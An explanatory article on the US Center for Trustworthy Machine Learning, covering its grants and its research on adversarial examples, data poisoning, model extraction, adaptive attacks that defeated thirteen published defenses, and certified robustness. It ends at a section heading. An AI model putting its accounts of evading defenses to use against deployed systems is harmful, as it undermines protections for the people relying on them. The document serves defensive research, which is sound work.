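# The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning: a US research project on attacks against machine learning

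## What was the center, and who paid for it and ran it?

The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning (CTML) was a research project at six American universities that studied attacks on machine learning systems and defenses against them. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out its own rules from examples; the finished program is called a model. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government agency that funds much of the country's university research, paid for the center with about $10 million, starting in October 2018. Patrick McDaniel, a professor of computer security then at Pennsylvania State University (Penn State), directed it. The center had no laboratory of its own. Its members stayed in their departments and kept their other projects and sponsors, so telling which work belongs to the center takes some care.

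### The problem as it stood in 2018

By 2018, models matched or beat people on some recognition tasks, but researchers already knew that the same models were easy to fool. The National Science Foundation listed the known weaknesses in the press release that introduced the center, *NSF announces $78.2 million to support frontiers of cybersecurity, privacy research*: attackers could deceive image recognition systems, slip malicious software past the models that look for it, and tamper with a model while it was still learning. McDaniel argued in the release that researchers had a chance to work out the theory of robust learning before critical systems came to depend on machine learning.

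Most of this research concerns the adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Write f for the model and x for an ordinary input to which the model gives the correct label, f(x). An adversarial example is then a second input x′ for which

d(x, x′) ≤ r and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

Here d is a measure of the distance between two inputs, and r is the perturbation radius, the largest change that the attacker may make. What a given r allows depends on the choice of d. For example, a model receives a color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel. One common choice of d is the largest change to any single number. With r = 8, the attacker may then shift every number by up to 8, which a person looking at the picture will barely notice. Another common choice is straight-line distance, the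 square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under this measure, a large change to a few pixels can be as far from the original as a tiny change to all of them.

Requiring the change to be small is a proxy for requiring that a person still see the same thing in x′ as in x, which is harder to define. If the attacker could repaint a cat as a dog, "dog" would be the correct answer.

The National Science Foundation's *CAREER* abstract, which describes a separate grant on robust machine learning, gives the example of a small sticker on a stop sign that could lead a self-driving car to read it as a speed limit sign. The sticker changes a few pixels a great deal and leaves the rest alone, so limiting the change to 8 steps for each number in the image would rule out this attack, even though it is easier to carry out on a street. Researchers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of what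 the attacker knows, may change and wants. The person with the sticker can alter the sign but cannot edit the image inside the car's camera, probably does not know the details of the car's software, and wants one particular wrong answer. Another attacker might have a full copy of the model and accept any mistake at all, so a defense that works against one attacker may fail against the other.

To compare defenses, researchers use robust accuracy. For n test inputs x₁, …, xₙ with true labels y₁, …, yₙ, it is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the worst change within the radius:

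robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of i for which f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ with d(xᵢ, x′) ≤ r.

Nobody can try every possible change to a photograph, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that the model still labels correctly. Suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 pictures correctly and an attack finds a successful change for 400 of those. The measured robust accuracy is 55%. If a better attack succeeds on another 100, the figure drops to 45%, though the model hasn't changed. Accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Certified robustness gives a lower limit, because it is a mathematical guarantee that no change within the radius can alter the model's answer to a given input.

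Data poisoning and model extraction are two other kinds of attack, and neither involves disguised inputs. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data to change what the model learns, for instance by adding malicious programs labeled "harmless" to the collection a virus detector will learn from. In model extraction, the attacker copies a model by sending it queries and training a new model on the queries and answers. The attacker gets the copy for the price of the queries, without paying to develop the original, and can also search it in private for adversarial examples, since an input that fools one model often fools another that does the same job.

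### The award and the people

NSF announced the center on October 24, 2018, according to EnterpriseTech's *NSF Funds Cybersecurity, Trusted AI Research* (2018). The award was $9,979,647 over five years, which Penn State gave as $9.98 million and most other announcements rounded to $10 million. It was a Frontier award, the largest kind of grant in NSF's Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program (SaTC), for projects that span several universities. NSF put the center at the head of that year's portfolio of more than 225 new projects in 32 states, worth $78.2 million in total. If the full award counts toward that total, the center received about an eighth of the money, and the other projects averaged about $300,000 each.

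Seven professors led the work in 2018: McDaniel at Penn State, Dan Boneh and Percy Liang at Stanford, Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, Kamalika Chaudhuri at the University of California, San Diego, Somesh Jha at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and David Evans at the University of Virginia. The UVA Security Research Group's *Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, an announcement by Evans's own group, lists the same names. Boneh is a cryptographer, Liang and Chaudhuri work mainly on machine learning, and McDaniel, Evans, Jha and Song came from computer security, where researchers normally assume that an opponent reads their papers. The mix was deliberate, and McDaniel expected it to produce new thinking.

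Accounts of the membership differ on the number of universities and the Berkeley lead. One version of UC San Diego's *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* refers to seven universities but names only six. The engineering school's version of the same text, *$10M grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2018), has six, as does NSF's list, so "seven" looks like a mistake. The Berkeley lead changed from Song in the 2018 announcements to Jacob Steinhardt in *The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (McDaniel, Hasan and colleagues, 2022), a poster for a June 2022 meeting of NSF grant holders.

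### What the researchers proposed to do

The center's broad goal, according to its grant abstract, was to develop a scientific understanding of the risks of machine learning and the tools, metrics and methods to manage them. The abstract, which is reproduced in full on Grantome, a database of research grants, divides the work by the kind of attack.

The researchers' first aim was to find ways to defend trained models against adversarial inputs. They emphasized formally grounded measures of how robust a defense is, and a better understanding of the resources attacks require and the limits of what attacks can do. For attacks on training data, they planned to develop new training methods that resist manipulation and measures of how well a model withstands corrupted data.

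The remaining direction, the abuse of advanced models, covers two quite different problems. The first is the use of generative models, which produce text, pictures or sound, to make convincing fakes. When a swindler uses one to make a fake video, the model is working as designed, and the victim is whoever believes the video. The second is the theft of a model by someone who interacts with it, which harms the model's owner. NSF's press release mentioned only the first problem. The plan predates ChatGPT by four years, and the abstract doesn't mention chatbots or language models by name.

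In a later summary slide, the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning kept the same division and listed three problems in the field: understanding of the threats is fragmented, attackers adapt to get around defenses, and strong provable guarantees are lacking. The abstract also promised teaching and outreach, including an online course and an annual conference.

### Six linked grants, and how to recognize the center's papers

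NSF funded the project through linked grants, one for each university, rather than sending the whole sum to Penn State for McDaniel to share out. NSF marks such grants with the word "Collaborative", which appears in the project's full title, *SaTC: CORE: Frontier: Collaborative: End-to-End Trustworthiness of Machine-Learning Systems*. CPS-VO, a website for researchers with NSF grants in security and related fields, has separate entries for Berkeley and Virginia with the same title, abstract and dates (October 1, 2018 to September 30, 2023).

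| University | Lead in 2018 | NSF grant number |
|---|---|---|
| Penn State | Patrick McDaniel | 1805310 |
| Stanford | Dan Boneh, Percy Liang | 1804222 |
| UC Berkeley | Dawn Song | 1804794 |
| UC San Diego | Kamalika Chaudhuri | 1804829 |
| Wisconsin–Madison | Somesh Jha | 1804648, and 2343611 from 2022 |
| Virginia | David Evans | blank in CPS-VO's entry |

Grantome ties grant number 1805310 to Penn State. A CPS-VO list of projects in the same program gives only that number in McDaniel's entry for the center, though it gives several for other joint projects, including four for one on the security of smart household devices. The center's summary slide also lists all six universities under 1805310. A search for papers under only that number would miss much of the other five groups' work.

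Grant numbers are the best evidence of what the money paid for, because American researchers usually cite them when they thank their sponsors at the end of a paper. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), from McDaniel's group, is typical. It acknowledges CNS-1805310, where CNS stands for NSF's Division of Computer and Network Systems, and two awards from the US Army's research offices. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, credits the Stanford grant, CNS-1804222, with part of Florian Tramèr's support. (An adaptive attack is a test attack designed against a particular defense by someone who knows how it works.) Tramèr also had money from the Swiss National Science Foundation and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, and his coauthors had funding from Google, the German research ministry and the US defense research agency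 DARPA, among others. The center can therefore count such papers among its results, but it can seldom claim to have paid for all of the work.

A member's name on a paper is weaker evidence that the paper came from the center. McDaniel's curriculum vitae, *Patrick Drew McDaniel*, lists a separate Army contract of $436,677 for work on attacks against machine learning from 2019 to 2022, in the middle of the center's life and on nearly the same subject. Anyone who skipped the acknowledgments could mistake a paper from that contract for a center paper. It is therefore sensible to attribute a paper to the center only if its acknowledgments list one of the linked grants or the center included it in its own material.

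### Where the money went, and when it stopped

Three sources give different figures for Penn State's share. Grantome lists $2,954,421 for grant 1805310. The *SaTC* entry in Penn State's own database of research projects lists $4,971,520. McDaniel's curriculum vitae lists $2,044,550 out of a total of $9,649,366, which is lower than the announced award. None of the sources breaks down its figure for Penn State, so any explanation of the differences is a guess. Grantome labels its figure "fiscal year 2018", and NSF often pays large awards in installments, so that figure may be what the agency had committed at the start, and Penn State's may be the total by the end. The dates in the curriculum vitae, August 15, 2018 to March 31, 2023, also differ from the award's, which suggests that McDaniel took his figures from an earlier budget.

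McDaniel's move from Penn State to UW–Madison further complicates the sums. He joined in August 2022, and the university's computing school, CDIS, included him in *CDIS Welcomes Seven New Faculty Members*. According to the school's *Professor Patrick McDaniel Takes CDIS to New Heights*, he remained the center's director and brought research assistants with him from Penn State, including Ryan Sheatsley, a doctoral student who worked on the security of machine learning.

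A new Wisconsin grant followed within weeks. The *Satc* entry in HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists grant 2343611 for $3,366,846, with a start date of October 1, 2022 and the center's title and abstract. Wisconsin already had its original grant under Jha. HigherGov does not name the lead researcher on the new one, but the timing suggests it was McDaniel, because NSF can transfer the unspent part of a grant to a new university under a new number when the grant holder moves. If that happened here, some of the $3,366,846 may also be included in the Penn State figures and in the original $9,979,647, and adding the amounts would count that money twice.

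The Penn State grant was due to end on September 30, 2023, and closed a month later, on October 31. The new Wisconsin grant was first due to end on September 30, 2024, but NSF later moved the date to September 30, 2026, so the five-year project could run for eight years. HigherGov last updated its entry in April 2025, when the grant was still open, and the entry contains no final report on outcomes. On his website, in *Areas of Expertise and Qualifications and Leadership*, McDaniel describes himself as the center's director and as associate dean for research in Wisconsin's College of Computing & Artificial Intelligence. The page is undated, so it doesn't show whether NSF extended the grant again after September 2026.

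## How well could trained models be defended against adversarial examples?

Many defenses published around the time the center opened were much weaker than they looked. The best evidence comes from Tramèr and colleagues, whose 2020 paper acknowledges the center's Stanford grant. They attacked thirteen published defenses again and lowered the accuracy of every one, although nearly all of the inventors had already tested their defenses with adaptive attacks.

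### Thirteen defenses, tested again

In 2017 hardly anyone tested a new defense with an adaptive attack. About a third of papers did so in 2018, and almost all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether this better testing had led to better defenses. They chose thirteen defenses from three leading machine learning conferences, so independent reviewers had already judged each one sound. When two defenses rested on the same idea, they took only one. They reported the result for every defense they had chosen, and all thirteen failed. The sample covers a wide range of ideas but isn't random, so this result doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field.

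The inventors of all thirteen defenses claimed that their models could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of how they worked. For each defense, the team read the paper and the code, listed reasons the original test might have missed something, and then built and revised its own attack. The table gives four of the results, all for color photographs of 32 by 32 pixels and an attacker who may change each color value in the image by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

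| Defense | What the test measured | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | Robust accuracy | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Robust accuracy | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, stronger version | Robust accuracy | 55% | 37% |
| The Odds Are Odd | Share of adversarial examples detected | 71.4% | 0% |

Three of the rows include adversarial training, which means generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the model the right answers to them. It is the simplest defense in the field, and in all three cases it would have worked better alone. For instance, the network used in ME-Net reaches more than 40% with ordinary adversarial training, but 32% with ME-Net's additions. This is probably because a model learns to resist only the attack it is trained on. If the additions make that attack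 worse at finding inputs that fool the model, the model is never trained on the inputs it most needs to learn from.

The same weakness explains why the original tests misled people. An attack is a search: a program gives each candidate input a score, changes the input a little in whatever direction raises the score, and repeats. If the search comes back empty, either there is nothing to find or the search was poor, and the robust accuracy looks the same in both cases. Tramèr and colleagues found several common ways for a search to be poor:

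- Researchers reused an adaptive attack that had beaten some earlier defense, without changing it to suit the new one.
- The score didn't track success. A higher score has to mean that the model is closer to a mistake, or even a perfect search for the highest score may miss.
- The search stopped too early, or ran only once. Repeating it from new starting points can lower the measured accuracy by ten points or more.
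- The attack had so many parts that nobody could tell which of them had failed.

The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones in the original papers and used only well-known tools. The problem was how people tested their defenses, and better technology wouldn't have fixed it. The team contacted the researchers behind all thirteen papers before publication, and those behind twelve replied and confirmed the results. The new figures are only upper limits on robustness. The team didn't claim that the ideas behind the defenses were worthless, and found some real robustness in ME-Net, for example, in a part of the model trained on images with missing pixels.

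Tramèr and colleagues argued that a standard program couldn't do this testing, because for any given attack someone can build a defense that stops that attack and is still weak. For example, a detector trained to recognize the traces that one attack program leaves in an image would stop that program but perhaps no others. They also had some evidence from AutoAttack, the best automated test at the time. It had already been run on four of the thirteen defenses, and it only partly succeeded against two that the team's own attacks defeated completely. It also couldn't be applied directly to defenses that detect and reject suspicious inputs.

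The argument is convincing for any fixed list of attacks. The team also wrote that no automated tool, however sophisticated, could fully do the job. That doesn't follow, because a program that could read a new defense and design an attack for it would be doing what the human testers did.

### A guarantee for film reviews

Certified robustness doesn't depend on how good an attack is. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues achieved it for one kind of attack on text, word substitution, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019). All four authors were at Stanford, but the grant number they acknowledge, 1805310, is Penn State's.

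In their threat model, the attacker may replace any number of words in a text. Each word has up to eight permitted substitutes that are close to it in meaning, and a filter removes those that would make the text read oddly. Even mild changes can fool a model. One model that classified film reviews as positive or negative got a review right when it contained the words "I've finally found a movie worse than", but wrong when "discovered" replaced "found". Trying every combination is infeasible because the median review in the test has about 10³¹ permitted versions.

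Jia and colleagues instead worked out limits on what the model could answer, using a method called interval bound propagation that other researchers had developed for images. A language model of this kind first turns each word into a list of numbers. For each position in the list, the method takes the smallest and largest value among the word and all its substitutes, which gives an interval. It then carries the intervals through the model's calculations one step at a time. Most steps multiply the inputs by fixed weights and add the results:

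z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ + c.

To find the lowest possible z, the method takes the bottom of the interval for every input with a positive weight and the top for every input with a negative weight. The highest z comes from the opposite choices. When a step applies an increasing function, the method applies that function to both ends of the interval. When a step multiplies two uncertain numbers, the limits are the smallest and largest of the four products of their end points. Jia and colleagues worked out this last rule, and another for a step that turns scores into proportions, because the method needs both to handle language models.

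A small example shows how a certificate comes about. Suppose a review has two words and the model represents each by a single number. Over all permitted substitutes, the first number, a, lies in [0.6, 0.9] and the second, b, lies in [0.1, 0.4]. The model computes the score 2a + b − 1 and calls the review positive if the score is above zero. Both weights are positive, so

lowest score = 2 × 0.6 + 0.1 − 1 = 0.3

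highest score = 2 × 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 1.2.

Even the lowest score is above zero, so no permitted substitution can change the positive label, which is therefore certified. The calculation takes two lines regardless of the number of substitutes.

The calculated limits can be wider than necessary. Suppose a and b are instead two numbers describing the same word, which has only two permitted forms, (0.6, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). The real scores are then 0.6 and 0.9, but the method gives a lowest score of 0.3 because it allows for a word at (0.6, 0.1) that doesn't exist. If the model subtracted 1.4 instead of 1, the real scores would be 0.2 and 0.5, both positive, but the calculated minimum would be −0.1 and the method would fail to certify a safe review. Such errors can grow with each step of the calculation.

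For this reason the researchers built the method into training. An ordinary model learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Theirs learned by reducing a weighted mix of this loss and the upper limit on the loss that any substitution could cause. This pushes the model toward calculations with tight limits. The results below are for the best of their three film review models, on 1,000 test reviews.

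| Training method | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified training | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the two figures in each row. For certified training, the figures are less than one percentage point apart, and no attack of this kind could reduce the model's accuracy on these reviews below 74.2%. Data augmentation, the usual remedy at the time, added four randomly altered copies of each training review, too few of the 10³¹ possible copies to teach the model much. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%.

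The advantage was smaller on short texts, where an attacker has fewer words to change. A second task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The simpler of the two models scored 75.0% under attack with certified training and 68.5% with data augmentation.

Certified training lowered accuracy on unaltered film reviews from 89% to 81% and made each pass through the training data take two to four times as long. But computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took only 5 seconds, while the attack on the same reviews ran for more than three hours.

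The guarantee covers only the substitutions on the list, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who adds a word, deletes one or rephrases a whole sentence. Jia and colleagues thought the method could in principle handle typing errors, which allow many more variants of each word, but they didn't test this. They also left open whether it could give useful limits for tasks such as translation, where the output is text rather than a single label. The models were also small, even for 2019. The one that processed a review word by word, and so had the longest chain of calculations, reached only 63.0% certified accuracy.

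### Data that has to obey rules

A list of permitted words is one way to limit what an attacker may change. In network security, the data itself sets limits. Any combination of pixel values makes a picture, but some combinations of values in a network traffic record are impossible. For example, TCP and UDP are both protocols for sending data across the internet, but only TCP uses control markers called flags. An attack program that alters traffic records as freely as photographs may produce a UDP record with TCP flags, which no real network would generate and a security system could simply discard. It seems plausible that such rules, known as domain constraints, would protect a model without any further effort.

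Members of the center first reported that constraints on what counts as a valid input do not appear to make models robust to adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues tested models that sort network traffic into harmless traffic and various kinds of attack. Whenever their attack changed one entry in a record, it adjusted the others to keep the record valid. It succeeded more than 95% of the time, about as often as similar attacks on pictures. When it could control only five randomly chosen entries out of 41, it still worked in slightly under half of cases.

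A year later, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) concluded that constrained domains are inherently more robust, which seemed to contradict the group's earlier work. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, which acknowledges the center's Penn State grant, reports that up to 82% of the adversarial examples from a standard attack violated the data's constraints. Enforcing those constraints restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy.

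The researchers had first found the rules with a program that started with every possible rule of a certain form, went through the real records one by one, and deleted each rule that a record broke. If the data shows remote logins only over TCP, clock signals only over UDP, and address lookups over both, the remaining rules forbid remote logins over UDP and clock signals over TCP. The program kept 5,330 rules for a set of network traffic and 1,995 for a set of 10,000 web pages, half of them phishing pages that imitate real sites to steal passwords. Some rules may remain only because the data contained no exception by chance, so the researchers chose the form of rule that excluded the fewest records, which favors the attacker. Rules learned from the training data alone wrongly rejected 1.7% of new, genuine network records and 0.45% of new, genuine web pages.

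Next they ran the standard attack and tried to repair the adversarial examples with a logic program, which could change up to a fifth of the entries in each one to make it obey the rules. If an example still broke a rule, the researchers counted it as a correct answer by the model, reasoning that a real system would reject it. The 34% figure is for the web pages, where about 40% of the examples could not be repaired. Some of the regained accuracy therefore came from discarded examples, and some from repaired ones that no longer fooled the model.

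The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different attacks. The 2020 attack took the rules into account from the start, while the standard attack in 2021 ignored them and its examples were repaired afterwards. Sheatsley and colleagues also tried a new attack in 2021 that changed one entry at a time and so disturbed fewer relationships between entries. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke the rules, compared with nearly 60% for the standard attack, and the logic program could repair almost all of those that did. An example that obeys the rules doesn't necessarily fool the model, so this result alone doesn't show that the protection disappears. The papers also used different data. The 2020 paper had no phishing pages, and the 2021 paper cut the network records from 41 entries to 11.

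Still, an attacker who knows that a system enforces such rules will plan around them, and by the standard Tramèr and colleagues applied to the thirteen defenses, the rules should be judged against that attacker. The 2021 result is better evidence that tests with standard attacks overstate the danger to network and phishing detectors than that the rules keep out a determined attacker.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

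These results date from 2019 to 2021, and scores on image tests have risen since. Researchers usually compare models on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image models. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analyzed all 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench's four main rankings, and a method called MeanSparse produced the top model in each.

| Image test | Largest change allowed | Best robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images |
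|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 categories) | 8 out of 255 per number | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | straight-line distance of 0.5, with numbers scaled from 0 to 1 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 categories) | 8 out of 255 per number | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 categories) | 4 out of 255 per number | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The first row uses the same photographs and perturbation radius as the four results listed earlier from the new tests of published defenses. Ordinary adversarial training gave the ME-Net network more than 40% accuracy in that setting, so 75% looks like a large improvement, though the networks and attacks differ. The best model in the ranking still gets about a quarter of the pictures wrong after changes a person would barely notice. On ImageNet, where the attacker may change each number only half as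 much, the best model gets more than a third wrong.

Progress on these rankings has also stalled. In July 2026 Bunzel found no model on RobustBench newer than 2024, so its records have not changed since then, though someone may have done better without submitting the result. The scores come from AutoAttack, the automated test that had fallen short on two of the thirteen defenses, and RobustBench's maintainers invite others to submit adaptive attacks that lower them. Similarly, defenses of language models that blocked almost every harmful prompt in their inventors' tests have often failed against attacks designed specifically for them.

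## Does robustness have to cost accuracy or need more data?

Defended models usually do worse on ordinary inputs, as the models with certified training did on film reviews. Two 2018 papers argued that such drawbacks may be unavoidable, one because robustness can conflict with accuracy and the other because it needs more training data. Theorists at the center found that whether they are unavoidable depends heavily on how far apart the classes are. If the classes are far enough apart, a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust, but learning one may still take far more data.

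### The two arguments of 2018

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input belongs to one of two classes and has one strong feature, which indicates the correct class 95% of the time, and many weak features. Each weak feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered slightly above zero for one class and slightly below zero for the other. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and the centers are 0.03 and −0.03. A single weak feature barely helps identify the class, but the average of all 10,000 identifies it more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class.

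The strong feature is wrong for 5% of inputs. To reach 99% accuracy, a classifier can get at most a fifth of these wrong, so it has to follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. The attacker can create the same disagreement in the other 95% of inputs, where the classifier will then be right at most a fifth of the time, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. A classifier that used only the strong feature would be 95% accurate with or without the attack. More data wouldn't remove this conflict between accuracy and robustness, but the argument assumes that the classes overlap and that the attacker can move the weak features all the way from one class's center to the other's.

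In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two overlapping bell-shaped clouds of points, one for each class, with d numbers per point. They set the overlap so that a single training example was enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. For a fixed perturbation radius, the number of examples needed for robust learning grew roughly with √d, whatever the learning method. For a small color photograph with 3,072 numbers, √d is about 55.

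This result depends on the kind of data too. If every number in an input can take only two values, a classifier can round each number back to one of them and erase any small change, so one example is again enough. Pictures of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which may be why defenses work much better on them. On CIFAR-10, the small color photographs from the earlier tests, Schmidt and colleagues found that a network with adversarial training resisted attacks on practically all its training pictures but on only 47% of new ones. It labeled about 87% of new pictures correctly when they were unaltered.

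### Classes that lie far apart

The San Diego group's reply to the first argument came from Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, which acknowledges the center's San Diego grant. They call data r-separated if inputs from different classes always lie at least 2r apart:

d(x, z) ≥ 2r whenever x and z belong to different classes.

For such data, they proved, there is a classifier that gets every input right and stays right under any change smaller than r. Let Dᵢ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest possible member of class i, and let the classifier choose the class with the smallest distance. If x belongs to class y, then D_y(x) = 0, and Dⱼ(x) ≥ 2r for every other class j. Moving an input by less than r changes each of these distances by less than r. For the altered input x′, therefore,

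D_y(x′) < r < Dⱼ(x′),

and the classifier still chooses y.

For example, suppose one class is the numbers from 0 to 1 and the other is the numbers from 3 to 4. The classes are 2 apart, so r = 1. Choosing the nearer class puts the threshold at 2, so an attacker who changes a number in either class by less than 1 can't move it across. A threshold at 1.2 is just as accurate on unaltered numbers, but a change of 0.3 would move 1 across it.

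Yang and colleagues then measured the distances in four image datasets. Each distance in the table is the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The radius of 0.031 for CIFAR-10 is therefore the usual 8 out of 255.

| Dataset | Usual perturbation radius | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
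| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The theorem requires a distance of more than twice the radius, and every dataset tested meets this condition once a few duplicate or very noisy pictures are removed. The house-number dataset had three such pictures among 73,257.

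This is weaker evidence than it looks. Two pictures count as far apart if just one of their thousands of pixel values differs a lot, so separation is easy. The classifier in the proof also needs the distance to every possible member of a class, including pictures nobody has taken. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that distances in a finite dataset don't prove that the full classes are separate. But the measurements do undermine using the 2018 example to explain image classifiers, because the classes in that example overlap.

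If classifiers that are both accurate and robust exist, training should be able to get closer to them than it did here. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network labeled 93.8% of new pictures correctly, but none under attack. An adversarially trained network labeled 83.5% correctly, and 43.5% under attack. It withstood the attack on about 93% of its training pictures, so it was robust mainly on pictures it had been trained on. The attack ran for only ten steps, and a stronger one might have lowered the accuracies under attack.

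Yang and colleagues tried dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network relies less on memorized details. They combined it with TRADES, a training method that penalizes a model if its output changes too much near a training example. On images of house numbers, in one setting, dropout raised robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4% and ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%. On CIFAR-10, dropout helped TRADES but slightly lowered robust accuracy with plain adversarial training.

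They concluded that the trade-off is not inherent but comes from existing training methods, and they suggested redesigning other parts of the process, such as the network's structure. Later progress fits this view. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the 2026 ranking is about as accurate on unaltered pictures as the undefended network in this experiment, although undefended networks have improved too.

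### When separated classes still need more data

The large gap between results on familiar and new pictures also fits the argument that robustness needs more data. That argument had assumed overlapping classes, so Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) studied classes that don't overlap in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*. The center included their result on its 2022 poster. They considered linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. They assumed that at least one such classifier makes no mistakes on the data, even under attack.

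Let n be the number of training examples and d the number of values in each. For a standard method that puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples,

expected ordinary error ≤ C/n.

For every learning method, there is some data of this kind on which

expected robust error ≥ c × d/n.

The constant c depends on the ratio of the data's width to the gap between the classes, not on n or d. Bhattacharjee and colleagues hold that ratio fixed as d grows. Reaching a given robust error can then take a number of examples proportional to d, while the number needed for the same ordinary error doesn't grow with d.

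The two classes on the number line show why. Suppose the highest training example from the lower class is 0.8, the lowest from the upper class is 3, and the learner puts its threshold halfway between them, at 1.9. It will classify every unaltered number correctly, but an attacker who can change a number by almost 1 can push nearly everything between 0.9 and 1 over the threshold. Only a threshold at 2 is safe, and to find it the learner must see examples close to the edges of both classes. With many dimensions, the boundary can tilt in many directions, so the learner needs more of these edge examples.

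The extra need for data disappears when the classes are further apart than the attack requires. If the attacker can change a number by only 0.5, any threshold between 1.5 and 2.5 is safe, including the one at 1.9. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a linear classifier could withstand changes of r + γ but the attacker is limited to r, a simple form of adversarial training that goes through the examples once achieves

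expected robust error ≤ C′ × Δ²/(γ²n),

where Δ is the largest distance between two inputs and C′ is a constant. The limit doesn't contain d. It does contain the spare room γ: halving γ makes the limit four times as large, and as γ approaches zero the guarantee becomes useless.

These formulas can't be used to calculate how many photographs a robust image classifier needs. The measured distances between images show that the classes are apart, but not that a flat boundary could separate them. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* that, for classifiers whose boundary can take any shape, requiring a little robustness moves the boundary only a little. If the most accurate boundary is smooth, the boundary with the best robust accuracy at radius r lies within a constant times r of it. If the most accurate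 boundary has corners, the distance is at most a constant times √r. These bounds hold even when the classes overlap.

But their guarantee for finite data requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with d, as (1/r) raised to a power between 1.5d and 3d. With ten numbers per input (d = 10) and r = 0.1, that is at least 10¹⁵ examples. The proof shows that this many are enough, and learning may succeed with fewer. Still, the result offers little reassurance about photographs with thousands of numbers.

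### Does the geometry of the data make attacks unavoidable?

Another argument for pessimism is based on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. In such a space, any region that holds even a small share of the data lies close to almost all the rest. So if a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, nearly every other input is close to one it gets wrong.

Suppose each input consists of 3,072 independent numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical input then lies at a straight-line distance of about 55 from the origin. A classical theorem implies that about 95% of inputs lie within a distance of 4 of any region that contains 1% of them. An attacker could therefore make any classifier with a 1% error rate misclassify nearly every input, using a change about 7% as large as the input.

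Real images don't follow this distribution, so the Virginia group measured concentration in actual datasets. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, looked for a region that contains at least a share α of the images but has as few others as possible within the perturbation radius. If E is such a region and E_r is E together with everything within r of it, then

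lowest possible error under attack = the smallest share of images in E_r, over all regions E with a share of at least α.

Nobody can search all regions, so Mahloujifar and colleagues enclosed the dense clusters of images in boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the region of mistakes. On CIFAR-10, they found a region that held 5.9% of test images, or 18.1% when they included images within a radius of 8 out of 255. Concentration therefore doesn't rule out a classifier with 5.9% ordinary error and 18.1% error under attack. A leading defended model at the time had 12.7% ordinary error and 53% error under attack. When the researchers set α to 12.7%, their estimate of error under attack rose to 29%, still far below the model's 53%.

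Two years later, *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) replaced the boxes with half-spaces, regions containing everything on one side of a flat boundary. The estimated unavoidable error on CIFAR-10 fell from 18.1% to 6.3%. The region already held 5.2% of the images before the attack, so the attack added only about one percentage point. On artificial data for which the right answer was 26%, the half-space method gave 26.4% and the box method gave 89.8%. Concentration of measure therefore explains very little of the weakness of CIFAR-10 classifiers against this attack.

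Both papers acknowledge the center by name and give the grant number 1804603, which is missing from the CPS-VO entry for Virginia.

### A robust classifier may exist and still be out of reach

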